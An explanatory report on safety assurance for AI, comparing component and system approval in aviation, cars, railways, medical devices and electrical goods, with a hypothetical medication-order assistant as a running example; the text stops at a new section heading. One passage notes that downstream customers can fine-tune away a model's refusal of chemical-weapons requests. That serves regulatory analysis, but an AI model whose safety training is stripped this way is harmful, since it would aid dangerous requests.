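# Lifecycle safety assurance for AI: assessing datasets, models, interfaces and whole systems

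## Why parts and finished products are assessed separately

Lifecycle safety assurance means gathering evidence that a product is acceptably safe, from the first design decisions until it leaves service. In aviation, the car industry, railways and medicine, manufacturers and regulators assess the parts, then the finished product, and keep checking the product while people use it. The same approach could apply to artificial intelligence (AI), where the parts include datasets and trained models as well as ordinary software. No regime yet applies the whole approach to general-purpose models, such as large language models, which suppliers sell without a single fixed use.

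The loss of a rocket in 1996 shows the value of assessing a part again inside the product, even though the second assessment can look redundant.

### The first flight of Ariane 5

The European launcher Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The European and French space agencies appointed the independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, whose report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to the conversion of a single number.

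Ariane 5 steered using an inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's attitude and movement and sent the figures to the main on-board computer. The system's software came almost unchanged from the previous launcher, Ariane 4. One routine aligned the system's sensors on the launch pad and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need this, but the project kept it to keep the software consistent with Ariane 4's.

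The routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold values above 32,767. The value could not reach that limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value overflowed. The processor then shut down, as the unit's specification required after any software exception. The backup unit, which had identical hardware and ran identical software, had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. The active unit then transmitted a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data, and the computer swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

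Engineers had tested Ariane 5's inertial unit extensively, including in environmental conditions harsher than any the rocket would impose. They had not tested it against the rocket's trajectory, because the project partners had jointly agreed to leave the trajectory data out of the unit's specification. Simulations of the complete flight, which used much of the real equipment, offered a second chance to do so. The original plan included the real inertial units, but in 1992 the project decided to replace them with software simulations, partly because the units were considered "fully qualified at equipment level". The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted that the arguments for this decision were technically valid, but still found a definite risk in assuming that a critical unit was validated by tests on its own or by past use on another rocket. When investigators later ran the unit's software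 with the real trajectory, they reproduced the failure.

The unit itself was partly at fault. The Board blamed specification and design errors in its software. An earlier analysis had found seven variables at risk of such an overflow. To limit the load on the processor, the team protected four and left three unprotected, reasoning that these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For horizontal velocity, that reasoning was correct on Ariane 4, where the same unprotected conversion had done no harm, but wrong on Ariane 5.

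### The basic vocabulary

The inertial unit was a component, a part that engineers can specify and test by itself. A system is a set of components combined with their hardware, users and procedures to do a job in a real setting. Here the system was the launcher with its ground equipment, crew and countdown. An interface is any point where components, outside tools or people exchange data, instructions or control. The link to the main computer was an interface, and it carried the diagnostic pattern without any electrical fault.

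Verification checks that something meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification is right for the intended purpose. The US National Academies' committee report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes verification as checking that the system is built correctly and validation as checking that it is the right system to build. Ariane's inertial unit did well at verification, but proper validation would have rejected its specification.

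Evidence consists of records, test results, analyses or field data offered in support of a stated safety claim. Test reports establish little without an argument that connects them to the claim. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The UK Ministry of Defence uses nearly the same definition in its ASEMS guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), and adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The use and setting are the most important parts of the definition. For example, a sound safety case for the inertial unit on Ariane 4 would no longer have held once the unit moved to Ariane 5. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted every mission-critical device to carry a declaration of its limits, because a stated limit on horizontal velocity would have revealed the mismatch. Such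 limits and assumptions are called a component's conditions of use.

### What each assessment can find

The usual argument for checking parts early is that it saves money. In *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, a NASA conference paper, Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004) estimated how the cost of correcting a mistaken requirement grows. A correction that costs 1 unit while the team is still working on the requirements costs 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during manufacture, 21 to 78 during integration and test, and from 29 to more than 1,500 once the product is in operation. These figures assume a project like a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite, and one of the three methods used to produce them relied on a hypothetical project.

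For software alone, the rule that late fixes take more effort than early ones is much less certain than its reputation suggests. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that late fixes did not consistently or substantially take more effort. They also traced the rule through the literature and found that nearly every citation led to one 1981 textbook and its related works, which used data from large systems of the 1970s. One weakness they disclose is that every project in their sample used the same development method, a product of the institute that employed two of the four researchers. That method may suppress the effect, though they think it does not because, in their view, it mostly records work and changes little about how people do it.

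Both results can be right. A programmer with modern tools can change a line of code cheaply at almost any stage, but no one can cheaply change a machined part that is already in orbit. A large model that needs a long and expensive training run is probably closer to the machined part, though neither study measured this.

A better reason for testing parts, independent of cost, is that engineers can put a part into conditions they cannot create for the whole. No test bench reproduces the accelerations of a launch, but the supplier of Ariane 501's inertial unit could have mounted it on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, that test would have exposed the fault.

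Other dangers do not exist in any single part, so testing the parts will not find them. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a method of hazard analysis, describes accidents in which every component did what it was designed to do. The Mars Polar Lander had sensitive sensors in its legs to detect touchdown. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, which engineers could have expected, but the software requirements did not cover them. The software shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Another case involved car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as parked cars do on a ferry. When the ferries reached port, the rental cars would not start, and the service stopped until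 enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson and Thomas argue that studying parts separately is enough only under certain conditions. The parts must operate independently, and each must behave the same alone as it does in the whole. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and it must be possible to examine interactions in pairs and add up the results. Weight meets these conditions, so the weights of the parts add up to the weight of the whole, but safety often does not meet them. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas promote their own method and choose accidents that support it, so their examples show that interactions between parts can create hazards, but not what share of accidents those hazards cause.

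Improving a part can make the product more dangerous. The textbook chapter *Safety* illustrates this with Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A thin-walled tank with a relief valve is safer than a thick-walled tank without one.

The parts still need to be tested as well as the finished product, especially with AI. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists Ariane 5 among failures that arose from interactions among components. But most of the report covers component failures, because current AI components are unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure by themselves.

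### The life cycle and the V-shaped model

Safety work begins with hazard analysis, in which engineers list the states that could lead to harm and what might cause them. They use the list to write safety requirements for what the system must do, what it must never do, and how often it may fail. They design the system to meet the requirements, build it, and test it. Once it is in operation, someone watches for faults and surprises. Each later change reopens some of the earlier questions. Finally, the operator retires the product and has to make sure that nothing else still depends on it. The National Academies give a similar sequence but stop at maintenance and documentation.

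The steps repeat because a safeguard can itself fail. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an electronics bay that might catch fire. The designers add a fire suppression system and must then consider what happens if that system fails. The paper also reports that no accident in modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. It attributes the failures to the validation of those requirements and to the earlier work of describing the environment and finding the hazards.

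Engineers usually draw the process as a letter V. The left arm descends from the needs of the whole product to the details of each part, the team builds the parts at the bottom, and the right arm climbs back through tests of larger and larger assemblies. Each test on the right answers a design step at the same height on the left. Ariane 5 had tests at every height:

| Design step (left arm) | Matching test (right arm) | What happened on Ariane 5 |
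|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the whole product | Validation of the complete system | Simulated flights ran with software stand-ins for the inertial units |
| Division of the work among components | Integration tests | The real inertial unit and main computer went through electrical and communication checks only |
| Specification of each component | Component tests | The inertial unit passed, against a specification without the new trajectory |

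The V is a simplification. Many software teams now build, release and correct in short cycles, and the National Academies point out that neither the V nor a diagram of such cycles captures well how people create and prevent harm. The V's pairing of steps with tests is still useful because an assessor can go through the left arm and look for the test that should match each step.

### Four layers for AI

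Applied to AI, the scheme has four layers. Assessors must establish whether the examples in the dataset are accurate and cover the conditions in which the product will work. They must then establish whether the model performs well enough across those conditions on cases it was not trained on. At each interface, they check whether data, instructions and control pass between the model, other software, outside tools and people as the design assumes. They also assess whether the deployed system as a whole is acceptably safe in its real setting and with its real users.

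The lower part of the V is harder to apply to machine learning. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement through the design to the lines of code that carry it out. A trained model gets its behaviour from data, so no line of code traces back to a requirement. The National Academies explain that each learned component has a set of training examples in place of a written specification, and that this set is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. A model may also learn something from the examples that nobody intended. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Aviation engineers have proposed a W-shaped version of the process for learned components.

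The supplier of a general-purpose model does not know where customers will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore conclude that whoever builds the application must carry out the early steps at the top of the V, from describing the environment to validating the safety requirements.

As a hypothetical example, a software company buys a general-purpose model and builds a medication-order assistant for hospitals. The model drafts drug orders, conventional software checks the dose in each draft, and a pharmacist approves or rejects the order. The company is the integrator, the organisation that builds a system from components, some of which it buys from others. It did not choose the model's training data, and the model's supplier never planned for prescriptions. Suppose the model drafts an order for a child but leaves out the age, which no specification required. The dose software receives no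 age, so it applies the adult range, as specified. The pharmacist sees that the order has passed the dose check and approves it.

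## How aircraft, cars, trains and medical devices are approved

The dose software in the hypothetical medication-order assistant relied on an age that no other part supplied. Companies that build physical products face the same problem whenever they buy a part, because the supplier can test the part thoroughly but has to assume a good deal about what will surround it. Regulators and standards bodies in aviation, road transport, railways, medicine and electrical safety have developed ways to record those assumptions so that someone can check them later. The regimes differ in who does the check and whether the law requires it.

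### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves equipment and aircraft separately. For common types of equipment, such as altimeters and seat belts, it publishes technical standard orders (TSOs). *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)*, an FAA guidance page for applicants, defines a TSO as a minimum performance standard for an "article", which can be a material, part, component, process or appliance. A manufacturer whose article meets the standard can obtain a TSO authorization, which approves the design and permits production. Installing the article in an aircraft requires a separate approval, because the FAA evaluates the article independently of where it will be installed. The installer must show that the article meets the airworthiness requirements of that aircraft model.

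A Technical Standard Order (TSO) authorization does not establish that a cockpit display will work in a particular aircraft. A display that has passed every test in its TSO for brightness, heat and vibration might still be partly hidden by the control column, or draw more current than the electrical supply can spare.

An authorization can also outlast the standard it was based on. When the FAA cancels a TSO, it issues no new authorizations against it, but manufacturers who already hold one may keep making the article unless the agency withdraws their authorization. A newly made part with a valid approval may therefore meet only an old minimum standard, and the installer is responsible for noticing this.

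The design of the whole aircraft needs a type certificate. Early in the project, the FAA and the applicant settle the certification basis, which is the list of airworthiness rules the design must meet, plus special conditions for any feature the rules do not cover. The applicant then shows compliance with each item by test, analysis or inspection. Even if the design meets every item, the FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is fit to fly.

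Some approvals fall between those for equipment and those for whole aircraft. The FAA's *DAH Subpart Matrix* (2022), an index of its certification rules, has separate entries for supplemental type certificates, which cover changes to an existing design, and parts manufacturer approvals, which let a company make replacement parts. A parts manufacturer approval lists the aircraft, engines or propellers that may use the part, so it leaves fewer questions about installation open than a TSO authorization does, but the part can be installed on fewer products.

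Once aircraft are flying, the FAA can correct a mistake by issuing an airworthiness directive. It does this when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. Directives are legally binding, and nobody may operate a product that does not comply. They can apply to an appliance as well as to an aircraft or engine, so one directive can cover a faulty part on every aircraft type that uses it.

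European regulators use directives in the same way, and in 2009 they used one to remove a part that had passed its minimum standard. On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its airspeed probes at high altitude, the autopilot had disconnected, and the crew had lost control. The accident had several causes, including the crew's response. The probes met the certification requirements for icing, but those requirements did not represent the ice crystals found at cruising height, and neither the probe's approval nor the aircraft's had tested the probe in those conditions. Three months after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to remove that model of probe from their A330s and A340s.

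### Cars

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator tests samples and orders recalls afterwards. The European Union requires official approval before sale. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a national authority certifies that a type of vehicle or part meets the technical requirements.

European law has two main categories of vehicle part. A component, such as a headlamp, can gain approval independently of any vehicle, while a separate technical unit can gain approval only for one or more specified vehicle types. This resembles the difference between a TSO authorization and a parts manufacturer approval, and it allows for parts that make sense only in a particular setting.

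A carmaker can obtain whole-vehicle approval step by step, by collecting certificates for the vehicle's systems, components and separate technical units. The authority then checks that each certificate is valid. Counting certificates alone would be a weak test, but the European Union adds a rule for parts that work only together with other parts of the vehicle. The authority approving such a part must narrow the scope of the approval and record on the certificate any restrictions on use and any special conditions for fitting. When a carmaker fits the part, the authority approving the vehicle must verify that the installation meets those restrictions and conditions. For these parts, European car law therefore requires something close to the declaration of limits that the Ariane 5 inquiry board wanted, along with an official check.

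An authority must refuse to approve a product that it finds presents a serious risk to safety, even if the product meets every requirement. It must then send its reasons and evidence to the other member states and the European Commission. Some testing rules make it harder to tune a product to the test. Test laboratories may choose any value within a permitted range, and after approval the authority takes samples from the factory at least once every three years, unless a specific rule sets another interval. The authority may also inspect the vehicle's software and algorithms as far as it considers necessary.

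Type-approval works best for properties that a laboratory can measure, such as the brightness of a lamp. For the electrical and electronic systems that control a car, the industry relies heavily on ISO 26262, an international safety standard. Engineers who follow it normally begin with the hazards of a particular vehicle and work down to requirements for each part, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. A company that sells the same chip or operating system to twenty carmakers cannot start from one vehicle's hazards, so ISO 26262 lets it develop the part as a "safety element out of context". *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024) explains that the supplier assumes what safety requirements a vehicle would place on the part and how everything outside the part is designed.

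The carmaker later has to confirm these assumptions. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) quotes the standard, which lets different products use such an element when the validity of its assumptions "can be established during integration". If an assumption does not fit the vehicle, somebody must analyse the effect. Suppose a supplier designs a brake-pressure sensor on the assumption that the car will detect within 50 milliseconds if the sensor stops sending data, but one carmaker's controller checks for this only every 200 milliseconds. The sensor's safety argument then has a gap in that car, even though the sensor itself has not changed. The carmaker can speed up the controller, show that 200 milliseconds is safe, or buy a different sensor.

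*A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology* calls such an element a "plug and play device". That term is too generous, since the same paper says verification has to show that the element is consistent with the requirements of the context where it is used. The paper also says that suppliers of configurable hardware should verify every possible combination of settings or argue why a smaller set is enough.

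General-purpose software that was not written for cars is harder to certify. *Certify the Uncertified* assessed whether a carmaker could use Jailhouse, an open-source program that divides one computer into isolated partitions, as a safety element out of context. It concluded that the certification would be far from complete, and that proving the partitions cannot interfere with each other would be only a start.

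ISO 26262 mainly addresses faults. A related standard, ISO 21448, covers parts that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. Learned components often fail in this way. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes the matching arrangement for suppliers under ISO 21448. Suppliers document the conditions that trigger a weakness, the weakness itself, and their assumptions about how the carmaker will use the part. They may also derive a target for how often the weakness may occur. The carmaker then tests the assumptions against the whole vehicle's functions.

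This depends on the list of assumptions being complete. A carmaker can confirm or reject an assumption that the supplier wrote down, but will probably never look for one that the supplier made without noticing. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that a standard may require techniques for finding assumptions without stating the argument that those techniques find them all. The paper proposes putting that argument into the safety case, where an assessor can question whether the supplier has considered how its part will fit into the manufacturer's system.

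### Automated driving

Automated driving systems bring learned components into vehicle approval. The European Union's type-approval rules for these systems are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission amended in March 2026 (European Commission, 2026). One revised provision concerns a manufacturer's safety management system, meaning the organisation, responsibilities and procedures it uses to control risk. The manufacturer must extend the relevant requirements, by arrangements such as contracts, to every organisation that helps develop, build or deploy the driving system, including any supplier of its driving software (European Commission, 2026).

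The worldwide rules on fully automated driving are not yet in force. The UN forum for vehicle regulations voted for them in June 2026, and they will become UN Regulation No. 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that they would take effect in about a month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. The notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, calls the text a draft and gives the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation becomes law in late January 2027 unless more than one fifth of them do. With the 62 members reported in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, blocking it would take 13 objections, and the June vote was unanimous.

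Members of that treaty, which dates from 1958, recognise each other's approvals. The US, China and Canada are not members. They voted to add identical rules to a second agreement, from 1998, which has no mutual recognition. Countries in the 1998 agreement may then put the rules into their own law, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The US road safety regulator has so far taken a softer approach, inviting comments in July 2026 on an update to its voluntary guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

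The UN rules require an automated driving system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. UN News reports that manufacturers must provide, among other things, an audited safety management system for the full life cycle, test environments that meet credibility criteria, continuous monitoring in service, and a device in each vehicle that records safety data. According to *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, approval is based on a safety case, and the system must drive safely within its operational design domain, the defined range of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as motorways in daylight.

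These rules move away from the laboratory tests of ordinary type-approval. A co-chair of the drafting group said that they depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the meeting record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. That seems right for a machine that will meet far more situations than any test track can reproduce, but it also leaves more to the judgement of assessors. GlobalAutoRegs records that the official guide for interpreting the rules was still a draft in autumn 2026, with a vote expected in March.

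A carmaker may buy the entire driving system from a specialist, so regulators have begun to ask whether the system could be approved separately from the car. In October 2026 the UK government and its vehicle approval agency submitted a paper on treating it as a separate technical unit. The summary by GlobalAutoRegs lists two benefits: the supplier would be audited independently, and the assessment would not have to be repeated for each type of vehicle. The paper also raises concerns that requirements would be difficult to divide between supplier and carmaker, that one might withhold information from the other, and that it is unclear who would be legally responsible. It suggests shared requirements for safety management, with the system still validated in actual vehicles. This is only a first discussion paper, and the actual car's braking distance, sensor positions and tyres would matter under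 any version of the proposal.

### Railways

Railway signalling has the most explicit chain of safety cases from component to installed system. The European standard EN 50129, which covers safety-related electronic systems for signalling, distinguishes three types of safety case. A generic product safety case covers a product that many railways could use, such as an axle counter, which counts the wheels entering and leaving a stretch of track to detect whether it is occupied. A generic application safety case covers a class of uses, such as a standard design for automatic level crossings that includes the axle counter. A specific application safety case covers one installation, such as the crossing on a particular road, with its own track layout, cabling and settings. It must address both the design for that site and the equipment as built and installed there.

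Each safety case states its safety-related application conditions, the rules that anyone using the product must follow. For an axle counter, these might include a maximum train speed, a minimum distance from other metal objects and a schedule of inspections. A team whose safety case relies on earlier ones must either show that its own design meets each of their conditions or pass the condition on in writing to whoever comes next.

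Some conditions are passed down to the staff who run the railway. Suppose the axle counter loses count after a power cut and somebody has to reset it. The product's designers cannot be sure that the track is empty then, so they set a condition that the railway must confirm it. The level crossing's designers cannot be sure either, so they pass the condition on. At the site, it becomes an instruction that the first train after a reset must approach slowly. The instruction protects people only if the signaller knows about it and follows it. A project that combines many products inherits a long list of such conditions, and tracing them all takes considerable work. An independent assessor reviews the safety case and can trace any condition from the product to where somebody fulfils it.

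### Medical devices

Medical regulators approve the finished device and generally not its parts. For most moderate-risk devices in the US, the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This is an unusual minimum standard because it depends on earlier products. For the riskiest devices, the manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. In Europe, independent organisations designated by governments assess all but the lowest-risk devices.

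The main standard for medical device software is IEC 62304, published in 2006 with an important amendment in 2015. It sets out how manufacturers must plan, develop, test and maintain software, and it requires more of them when a failure could cause more serious injury. It does not cover validation of the finished device, even when the device consists entirely of software.

Medical device manufacturers routinely buy or download software that wasn't developed for medical use, such as operating systems and databases. IEC 62304 calls this "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, a term that also covers older software with inadequate development records. The standard provides no certificate for SOUP. The device manufacturer identifies each item by name, maker and exact version. For all but the lowest safety class, it also specifies what functions and performance it needs from the item and what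 hardware and software the item requires. If a failure of the item could contribute to harm, the manufacturer reviews the developer's published list of known faults. It must also plan for upgrades, patches and the end of support.

In the hypothetical medication-order assistant, the bought general-purpose model would be SOUP if regulators treated the assistant as a medical device. The integrator could require each draft order to include the patient's age and weight, and test whether the model meets that requirement. The other duties would be harder. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers and changes it without changing its name, the integrator cannot identify the exact version. A database's list of known faults might include a particular command that returns the wrong date. A model's supplier can publish average scores and descriptions of typical errors, but the integrator cannot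 predict from these which prescription the model will get wrong.

IEC 62304 places the whole burden of assuring a component's safety on the integrator, which knows how the component will be used but may know little about its internals. This works tolerably well for an operating system, which has millions of other users and a long public record of faults. A new AI model has a much shorter record, so the integrator would have to depend more on protections outside the model, such as dosing software that rejects any order without the patient's age.

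### Electrical goods

The most familiar example of conditional approval for a part comes from the US safety certification company UL. It certifies finished products, such as kettles, under its listing service. It also offers component recognition for parts that are incomplete or restricted in use, such as a bare power supply that a manufacturer will build into a larger machine. Recognition does not mean that the power supply is safe for consumers to use on its own.

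UL's report on the part lists its conditions of acceptability. For the power supply, these might state the highest allowed surrounding temperature, require an enclosure that contains fire and keeps fingers out, and call for a new temperature test inside the finished machine. The machine's evaluator does not have to repeat the tests that the recognition covers, but has to confirm that each condition is met. Most are easy to check. The evaluator can measure whether the air around the power supply stays below 50 degrees and see whether there is an enclosure.

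UL is a private company and its certification is often voluntary in principle, but electrical codes, workplace rules and large retailers make many products hard to sell without it.

### The common pattern

| Regime | Approval of the part | Approval of the product | Minimum standard | What the part's approval leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (US) | TSO authorization | Type certificate, with separate approval to install equipment | The TSO for equipment; the certification basis for the aircraft | Whether the equipment suits a given aircraft |
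| Cars (EU) | Component or separate technical unit approval | Whole-vehicle type-approval | Technical requirements in EU and UN rules | Restrictions on use and conditions for fitting |
| Car electronics (ISO 26262) | No official approval; supplier's evidence for a safety element out of context | Carmaker's safety case | The standard's requirements, stricter for worse hazards | Whether the assumed requirements match the vehicle |
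| Automated driving (UN, draft) | None; first proposals only | Vehicle approval that rests on a safety case and audited management | At least a competent human driver, with no unreasonable risk | No separate approval yet |
| Railways (EN 50129) | Generic product safety case | Generic, then specific application safety case | Safety requirements from hazard analysis, with matching rigour | Safety-related application conditions |
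| Medical devices | None; manufacturer specifies and records bought-in software | Clearance or approval of the device | In the US, equivalence to an existing device, or reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Nearly everything, since no one has approved the part |
| Electrical goods (UL) | Component recognition | Listing of the finished product | The UL standard for the part or product | Conditions of acceptability |

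When a part has its own approval, that approval comes with conditions of use, and the integrator must show that the finished product meets them. The terms "restrictions on use", "assumptions", "application conditions" and "conditions of acceptability" all mean much the same thing. Under IEC 62304, parts have no approval of their own, but the device manufacturer must still document what it needs from the part and what the part needs to work.

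This arrangement saves work because one set of tests on a part can serve many products. The saving is greatest when the part has few connections to the rest of the product and its conditions are easy to measure. Car cybersecurity is a harder case. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* summarises a proposal to add approvals for individual electronic components to UN Regulation No. 155, which covers vehicle cybersecurity. At first, the proposal would admit only components that connect to nothing but power, or that read data through interfaces already approved. It drops separate technical units for now. According to GlobalAutoRegs, CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, also wants to exclude components needed for the vehicle's initial approval, arguing that cybersecurity depends on interactions across the vehicle and only the carmaker can see the whole design. Suppliers have an interest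 in avoiding a second approval, but their argument is consistent with Leveson and Thomas on the limits of studying parts separately.

### How well the analogy fits AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of approval to AI models. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme modelled on the FAA's type certificate for any model whose training would use more than a set amount of computation. A developer would need permission before training. During training, the developer and the regulator would draw up a certification basis, with an experiment for each requirement. A successful model would receive a deployment card stating the conditions for its release.

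The proposal cites aviation's safety record as a reason for optimism. American commercial flights caused two deaths between 2010 and the proposal's publication in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That record ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington and 67 people died. The long safe period and the collision are both weak evidence about type certificates alone, because flight safety also depends on pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control.

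The more serious problem with the comparison is that a certification basis depends on knowing what the product is for. An aircraft has to take off, fly and land, and engineers have spent a century listing the ways it can fail to do so. A general-purpose model may write a poem, a contract and a prescription within the same hour. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this difficulty, naming among the main obstacles the need for a specific and complete list of requirements and for experiments that reliably show that each one is met.

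Automated driving is an intermediate case, and it shows that a learned system can fit within an approval regime if its job is clear. But the newest designs are harder to assess in parts. Some use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to deciding how to steer, so an assessor has no separate perception component to test. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN drafting group to consider whether such systems need their own requirements. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan is concerned that outsiders can see little of how the model reaches a decision, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause after an accident.

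AI models also change faster than aircraft. A new airliner takes years to certify, and the design then stays in production for decades with controlled changes. Suppliers of general-purpose models may release several versions in a year. An approval process that takes longer than the life of the version under review would be useless, however good its tests. The Netherlands has proposed that car regulators audit how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and control of changes, so that each model update would not need a new approval. This would reduce delays, but a company that manages its AI well can still produce a bad model.

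Integrators can also modify an AI component in ways that few buyers of a power supply would try. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, examine companies that modify another company's model, for example by training it further on their own data. A developer may train a model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and a customer may then train that refusal away, on purpose or by accident. The supplier's test results then no longer describe the component in use. Williams and colleagues find that the supplier cannot predict every modification, and that the company making one may lack the access or information to judge its effects. They favour some obligations on suppliers now and direct rules for the modifiers later, if risks remain too high.

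The European Union's AI Act already requires suppliers of general-purpose models to provide information and documentation to certain users. Like the data sheet that comes with a part, this documentation is not an approval. It sets conditions of use only if it contains limits that an integrator can check, such as "Keep the surrounding air below 50 degrees." An instruction like "Review outputs before relying on them" is much weaker because it doesn't specify who should review them, how carefully, or how many errors a reviewer will miss.

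The analogy fits a finished AI product better than it fits a model. The hypothetical medication-order assistant has a known job, known users and recognisable ways to hurt someone, although the model inside it has none of these. The assistant's integrator can write requirements for drafting drug orders and, if the model's supplier allows it, keep using one version of the model while testing the next. A general chatbot sold directly to the public has no such narrow purpose and is nearly as open-ended as its model.

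## Defining the system, its hazards and the minimum standard

The integrator of the hypothetical medication-order assistant knows what its product has to do, so it can define "safe enough" before it gathers evidence. A limit on dangerous doses means little until someone has decided which errors count as dangerous, which patients the limit covers, and which people and machines make up the system.

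The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a detailed procedure for products that contain machine learning. Its March 2024 concept paper covers only learned components that assist people or work alongside them and whose models stop learning before approval. Six objectives, CO-01 to CO-06, cover the description of the system, and later ones cover its hazards and data.

These objectives are not yet law. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also released a draft of the next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no user present.

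### Users, tasks and functions

The right-hand column applies the six objectives to the medication-order assistant, with invented details.

| Objective | What the developer should do | Medication-order assistant |
|---|---|---|
| CO-01 | List the users, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise | Doctors who write treatment notes; qualified pharmacists who approve orders |
| CO-02 | State each user's goals and main tasks | The pharmacist reviews each draft and approves or rejects it |
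| CO-03 | Decide what the system consists of | Model, dose software, approval screen, pharmacists and pharmacy procedures |
| CO-04 | Describe how the system will operate, who does what, and in which conditions | General wards of one hospital, day and night; the model drafts and never sends |
| CO-05 | Record how users' views shaped the design | Pharmacists help to plan the product and take part in trials |
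| CO-06 | Break the functions down and assign each to a component | Drafting goes to the model, range checks to the dose software |

Later steps depend on the expected expertise in CO-01. If the safety argument assumes pharmacists experienced in children's medicine, it no longer holds when the hospital puts a newly qualified pharmacist on the night shift. Under CO-04, EASA also asks for scenarios in which the system performs badly. For the assistant, these might include a failure of the patient-record system, followed by several hundred delayed orders arriving at once.

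The breakdown in CO-06 separates the functions that depend on machine learning from those that do not. It can also reveal a function that nobody performs, such as supplying the child's age to the dose software in the earlier example. A developer who lists that function has to name the component responsible for it.

EASA then classifies the system by how much authority its users keep. A pilot who accepts or amends a suggested radio frequency still makes the decision, so EASA puts that kind of assistance at Level 1B. The medication-order assistant would also be Level 1B. If the hospital later let the assistant send routine orders unless a pharmacist intervened, it would move to Level 2 or higher, and the developer would have to prove more.

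### Where the system ends

For CO-03, EASA leaves the definition of "system" to each branch of aviation. On an aircraft, a system is a set of related items arranged to perform a function. In air traffic management, it includes people and procedures as well as equipment. A hospital pharmacy is more like air traffic management, because the pharmacist's decision is part of how the assistant works.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) adopts the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's rule that the system boundary should include the accident-related conditions over which designers have some control. Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts crime. Its developers may remove statistical bias from the model's output, but police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily will still make more arrests there, and those arrests may become training data for the next model.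 An analysis of the model alone will miss this feedback loop.

By Dobbe's rule, the assistant's integrator can leave out how ill the patients are, because the integrator cannot change that. It should include the fields that pass from the patient record to the model, the layout of the approval screen and the delivery of software updates. Bloomfield and Rushby count updates among the risks of any AI service, and cite the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

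The rule is awkward because the boundary depends on who draws it. The supplier of the bought model controls the training but not the pharmacy, so its boundary would exclude most of the conditions under which a wrong draft leads to an injury.

### From operating conditions to the model's domain

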